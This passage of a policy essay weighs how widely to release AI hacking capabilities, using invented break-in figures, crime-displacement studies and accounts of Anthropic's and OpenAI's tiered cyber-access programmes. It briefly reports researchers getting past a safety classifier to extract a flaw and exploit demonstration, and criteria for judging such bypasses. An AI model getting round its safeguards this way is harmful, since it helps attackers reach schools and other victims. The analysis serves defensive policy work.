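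Defensive use has also grown. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. That supports the argument that access helps defenders, though a scammer can reach thousands of people with one use, while a check usually protects only the person who makes it.

Comparing countries with and without official access doesn't reliably show how access affects misuse, because offenders get around the restrictions. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet people there appear throughout its report because they used resellers, false accounts or private networks that hid their location. Determined offenders may therefore already have a service that most honest people in their country don't, so opening it there would add mainly honest users and casual offenders. The share of users who misuse it could fall without any existing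 offender stopping. The number of people doing harm could still rise, as it apparently did when X gave everyone an easy way to undress strangers in images.

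## Deciding how widely to release a capability

Whoever releases a model has to decide how widely to release it before most of the evidence is available, but answering the questions in a fixed order helps show which guess matters most. It also helps to decide about each capability separately, because the same model may be able to check invoices and break into hospital computer systems, and people who need it for invoices rarely need it for hacking.

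1. Name the harm, narrowly enough that somebody could count it.
2. Name the main motive of the people who do it.
3. Estimate how access would change the number of attempts.
4. Estimate how fast defenders would adopt the same capability.
5. Ask where attackers would turn once some targets are protected.
6. Choose an access level.
7. Set signs, in advance, for tightening or widening it.

The first step needs a description as specific as "criminals break into small organisations' networks and demand money", because insurers and police can count such cases. "Cyber risk" is too vague. The specific description also makes the second step easier because it shows that the motive is money. Better honest work would draw away some of the people hired to help, but few of the organisers. If the harm were fake nude pictures of classmates, higher incomes would prevent almost no attempts and the victims would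 have no defence, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how many more people would make the pictures.

The procedure suits common harms. But if an attack could kill thousands and nobody can block it, the number of people able to launch it may be enough to decide, at the third step, how widely to release the capability.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model can find, fix and exploit flaws in the software that small organisations use. Criminals currently make 1,000 attempts a month to break into these organisations, and 100 (10%) succeed.

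If everyone gets the model, new attackers and more active existing ones raise the number of attempts by half, from 1,000 to 1,500. Wide access also reduces the need to attack, which then cuts attempts by a tenth, to 1,350. An attempt succeeds 6% of the time against an organisation that uses the model to defend itself and 15% of the time against one that doesn't.

If 60% of organisations adopt the defence and attackers pick targets without knowing which are defended, 810 attempts hit defended organisations and 540 hit undefended ones. About 49 attempts on defended organisations and 81 on undefended ones succeed, so break-ins rise from 100 to 130. If 90% adopt the defence, break-ins fall to 93. If a is the share of organisations that adopt it, the number of break-ins is 1,350 × (0.15 − 0.09a). Release breaks even when this equals 100, which happens when a is about 84%.

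| How attackers choose | Organisations defended | Break-ins a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | None | 100 |
| Blindly | 60% | 130 |
| Blindly | 84% | 100 |
| Blindly | 90% | 93 |
| A fifth of attempts on defended targets move to undefended ones | 90% | 115 |
| Only undefended targets | 90% | About 200 |

The guess about how many attempts lower need would prevent matters less than the guess about how many organisations would adopt defences. If lower need prevented no attempts, the share of organisations that must be defended for release to break even would rise from 84% to 93%. If only 60% were defended, lower need would have to prevent 31% of the 1,500 attempts for release to break even. That is close to the 38% cut in money-making crimes that $10,000 a year might bring among destitute young Americans, and it is far too hopeful to expect a similar cut among people who break into networks.

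How attackers choose their targets matters most. With 90% of organisations defended, 1,215 attempts would be aimed at defended ones if attackers chose without regard to defences. If attackers redirected only 76 of those attempts, about 6%, to undefended organisations, release would have no net benefit.

The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose there are 10,000 organisations, so each had a 1% chance of a break-in every month before release. If 90% adopt the defence and attackers target only the rest, those 1,000 organisations suffer about 200 break-ins a month, and each one's monthly risk rises to roughly 20%. That can't last long, because the victims will either buy protection or close. But the organisations that stay unprotected longest are likely to be those with the least money and staff, such as village schools.

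### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Displacement is criminologists' term for the shift of harm from protected targets, places or methods to less protected ones. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt published the best-known study of how protection affects other people. They examined LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that police can follow if someone steals it. Nothing on the car shows that it has one, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. Ayres and Levitt found that when the share of cars with LoJack rose by one percentage point, car thefts fell by about 20% in large cities and 5% in the rest of the state, and other crimes did not noticeably increase.

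A lock on the steering wheel works differently, because a thief can see it through the window and steal another car instead. The lock may still deter some thieves altogether, but it protects the owner partly by shifting theft to neighbours.

Ford put LoJack in all new cars of certain models in some Mexican states, so thieves could learn which cars had it, much as they can see a visible lock. The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of those cars fell by nearly half, but some thefts moved to neighbouring states where the same models had no trackers, which offset roughly a fifth of the reduction.

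Most other research supports this. René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies in 1994 and found no displacement in 22, some in the other 33, and complete displacement in none. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects in 2009. Displacement appeared in 26% of their observations, and in 27% crime also fell in nearby places the project had not covered.

These results are encouraging, but most of them concern offenders who would have to travel to another target and may not know the next neighbourhood. An online attacker can scan the whole internet from his desk. Bank card fraud in Britain is a closer comparison. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2008, card fraud in British shops fell by more than half, while fraud by phone, post and internet more than doubled. Online shopping also grew quickly in those years, so only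 part of the rise came from thieves changing methods.

AI defences can resemble either the tracker or the steering lock. When the kitchen-fittings firm matches invoices against its own orders, a fraudster can't tell from outside, so every firm that does this makes false invoices less profitable to send to anyone. Ayres and Levitt estimated that LoJack owners received less than a tenth of the benefit their trackers brought to society, so too few people bought one. Firms may neglect invoice checks for the same reason, which is an argument for subsidising the checks. Software updates are more like the steering lock, because attackers can often detect remotely which version a server runs and target those that haven't been updated.

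### What a delay buys

The worked example compared wide release with no release, but a developer can rarely keep a capability out of public use for long, because downloadable models come to have the same capability. The realistic alternative to immediate wide release is often to give the capability to approved defenders first.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a downloadable model with the same skill will be available in six months. Until then, approved defenders protect 30% of organisations, and attackers still make 1,000 attempts a month, with a 10% success rate against the rest. That makes 88 break-ins a month. If the company instead releases the model to everyone immediately, 60% of organisations are defended for the first six months and 90% for the next six, and there are about 1,340 break-ins over the year.

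If the company holds the model back and defenders use the time to get 90% of themselves ready before the downloadable model arrives, there are about 1,090 break-ins that year. If they waste the time and only 60% are ready, there are about 1,310. Holding the model back for six months therefore prevents 250 break-ins in the first case and 30 in the second.

A company can also release some of a model's skills while blocking others. The reduction in need comes from work such as bookkeeping and translation, which doesn't require hacking skills. If the company releases the model to everyone with its hacking skills blocked, the tenth of attempts explained by need might also disappear during the delay, and break-ins would fall from 88 a month to 79. This estimate is somewhat too optimistic, because a blocked model can still write a persuasive email to the person who holds the passwords.

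### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In 2026 the two leading American laboratories had to make this decision about cyber models. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

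At launch, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. This was a sensible group to start with if the aim was to limit displacement, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs the update.

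OpenAI chose a wider group. It started a pilot in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and extended it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams a week after Anthropic's announcement. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company rejected the idea that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to base access on objective criteria and increasingly automatic identity checks. Another reason, given in its action plan for cybersecurity, is that OpenAI doubts such skills will stay with a few American laboratories for long.

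The difference was smaller than the slogans suggest, because OpenAI also reserved its most permissive model for vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published software flaw to show how the levels of access differ. The ordinary model refuses to write a working attack on the flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes one for testing. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a limited group protecting critical infrastructure, will run the attack against a live website.

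By August, thousands of people had trusted access to OpenAI's models, but most of them could get little more help with the most sensitive work than the public could. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced tasks such as chaining several exploits together, while the version for most approved defenders answered 2% and the public version 1.5%.

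In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project, extending it to power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software is widely used, and for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the project.

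### The release and recall of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic tried to separate the model's skills in the way described above by releasing one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners and had fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers checked for hacking requests and sent them to a weaker model.

A classifier can't always tell defence from attack, since both may begin with a request to find flaws in code. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. With this margin, someone who tricks the classifier a little may get only a harmless answer that it would normally block.

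Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and show how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

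If an attacker could have used another model the same afternoon, the suspension prevented very little. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument holds unless the bypass gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

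Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted honest users more often during ordinary programming.

### From chosen partners to applications

Anthropic then looked for ways to share the model's benefits without letting people instruct it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They would receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but couldn't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also began building the model into other companies' security products, so the kitchen-fittings firm could benefit through a product it already buys. It also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

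In October Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as they stood in early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Studying malware, checking flaws, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
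| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking with permission | Developing exploits, authorised break-ins | Up to 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations testing systems such as power grids | The highest-risk techniques | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, about 50 organisations had access to one. By December, an independent researcher could apply for access with a paid account, a passport and a selfie taken on a phone. The conditions also address criminals' use of stolen access keys by banning long-lived keys, even in the lowest tier, from 15 December.

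OpenAI moved partly in the other direction. According to its help page, most approved defenders get standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, to get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of that. OpenAI had reason to be cautious with this model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that it turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI rated its cyber skills "Critical", a level above the previous cyber model's.

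### Who counts as a defender

One complaint about selective access is that AI laboratories now choose winners among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which more than 200 companies and governments had received by then. Which security company is ahead now depends on access to a model as well as on talent and data. Axios also noted that the laboratories can earn money from selective access while keeping the most frightening capabilities away from the public.

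A place on a list of approved users is a positional good as long as most rivals are not on it. Suppose two security firms compete for the same customers and only one has Mythos. The other has a strong reason to spend money on lobbying for access, which does not help find flaws. Restricting a capability can therefore move competition elsewhere, just as releasing it can. Widening the list reduces the advantage of being on it, but also increases the chance that someone on it is dishonest or careless with a password.

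Published criteria are better than lobbying. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude's safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon, after he applied under his own name. But at the middle tier, the rules favour established firms. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates. Two talented beginners who started a company last month can't meet these requirements yet. The rule probably also keeps out some criminals who set up new companies to apply.

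Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application to the highest tier. A European grid operator's testers may qualify, but their access depends on the US government's consent, and the June order showed how quickly that consent can be withdrawn. Anyone who supports wide access because it disperses power will find this hard to accept. The best answer to them is that the restriction should last only a short time.

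### What happened to patching and attacks

Finding flaws became much easier almost immediately. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Most of the usual 90 days for repairs had yet to pass, so the share was bound to rise. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code did better, making over 2,100 fixes in three weeks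 with a model that was already public.

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. The rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If half of the remaining organisations installed the patch in each 87-day period, reaching the 84% required in the invented example would take about 230 days, slightly longer than the six to seven months by which downloadable models trail in cybersecurity. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a delay of this length helps only if patching also speeds up.

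Attackers can be much faster. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, when one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They took a list of targets from a service that scans the internet, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so neither Glasswing nor OpenAI's identity checks could have stopped him. His list of targets also fits the steering-lock comparison, since he could search for organisations that ran the vulnerable program.

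Broader figures are less alarming. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of flaws discovered with AI. One of the company's researchers said that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. The low percentage is only mildly reassuring, because 1% of 10,000 flaws would be 100, and the attacker in August needed two. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group had concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws were discovered and exploited.

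None of this measures the effect of restricting access. The discovery and exploitation of flaws were already rising sharply before Mythos, according to a vendor report described in *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* (Scroxton, 2026), and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. The 10,000 flaws are the best evidence that the delay was worthwhile, because criminals with the same model could have found many of them too. Whether the delay prevented many attacks depends on how many of the repairs people had installed by the time comparable models spread.

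One round of repairs also doesn't finish the work. In November, months after Mozilla's large round of fixes, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Some may have been in newer code. But if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a head start with each one.

### Signs for tightening or widening access

The dispute over Fable 5 might have been shorter if the company and the government had agreed beforehand on what would justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed judging a bypass by four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gives attackers very little beyond what existing tools offer. A bypass that unlocked every hacking skill with a single message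 would score high on at least the first three criteria and could justify suspending a model within hours.

These criteria cover failures of safeguards. The worked example suggests other signs, which apply even when the safeguards hold.

| Sign | Change in access |
|---|---|
| A downloadable model can do the same thing | Widen, since the restriction now mostly holds back honest users |
| The defended share of targets passes the break-even point, and attackers aren't concentrating on the rest | Widen |
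| Attempts rise much faster than the estimate | Tighten |
| Victims are increasingly organisations without the defence | Widen the defence first, through updates and finished products, and hold back direct access |
| Approved users leak the model or misuse it | Tighten the checks, or admit fewer people |

Each sign needs a number and a date, such as 84% of small organisations protected by next June. Otherwise a laboratory can find a reason to do what it already wanted. Laboratories earn money by releasing a capability widely and gain influence by limiting it to a short list of users, so the figures should come from outside the laboratories where possible. For example, insurers know how many customers make a claim after a break-in, and security firms can scan for servers that still run old software.

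A developer who publishes open weights can't tighten access afterwards, whatever these signs show. In the worked example, such a developer should ask whether they would still publish if attackers sought out undefended organisations and there were 200 break-ins a month, rather than rely on the figure of 93 that follows if everything goes well.
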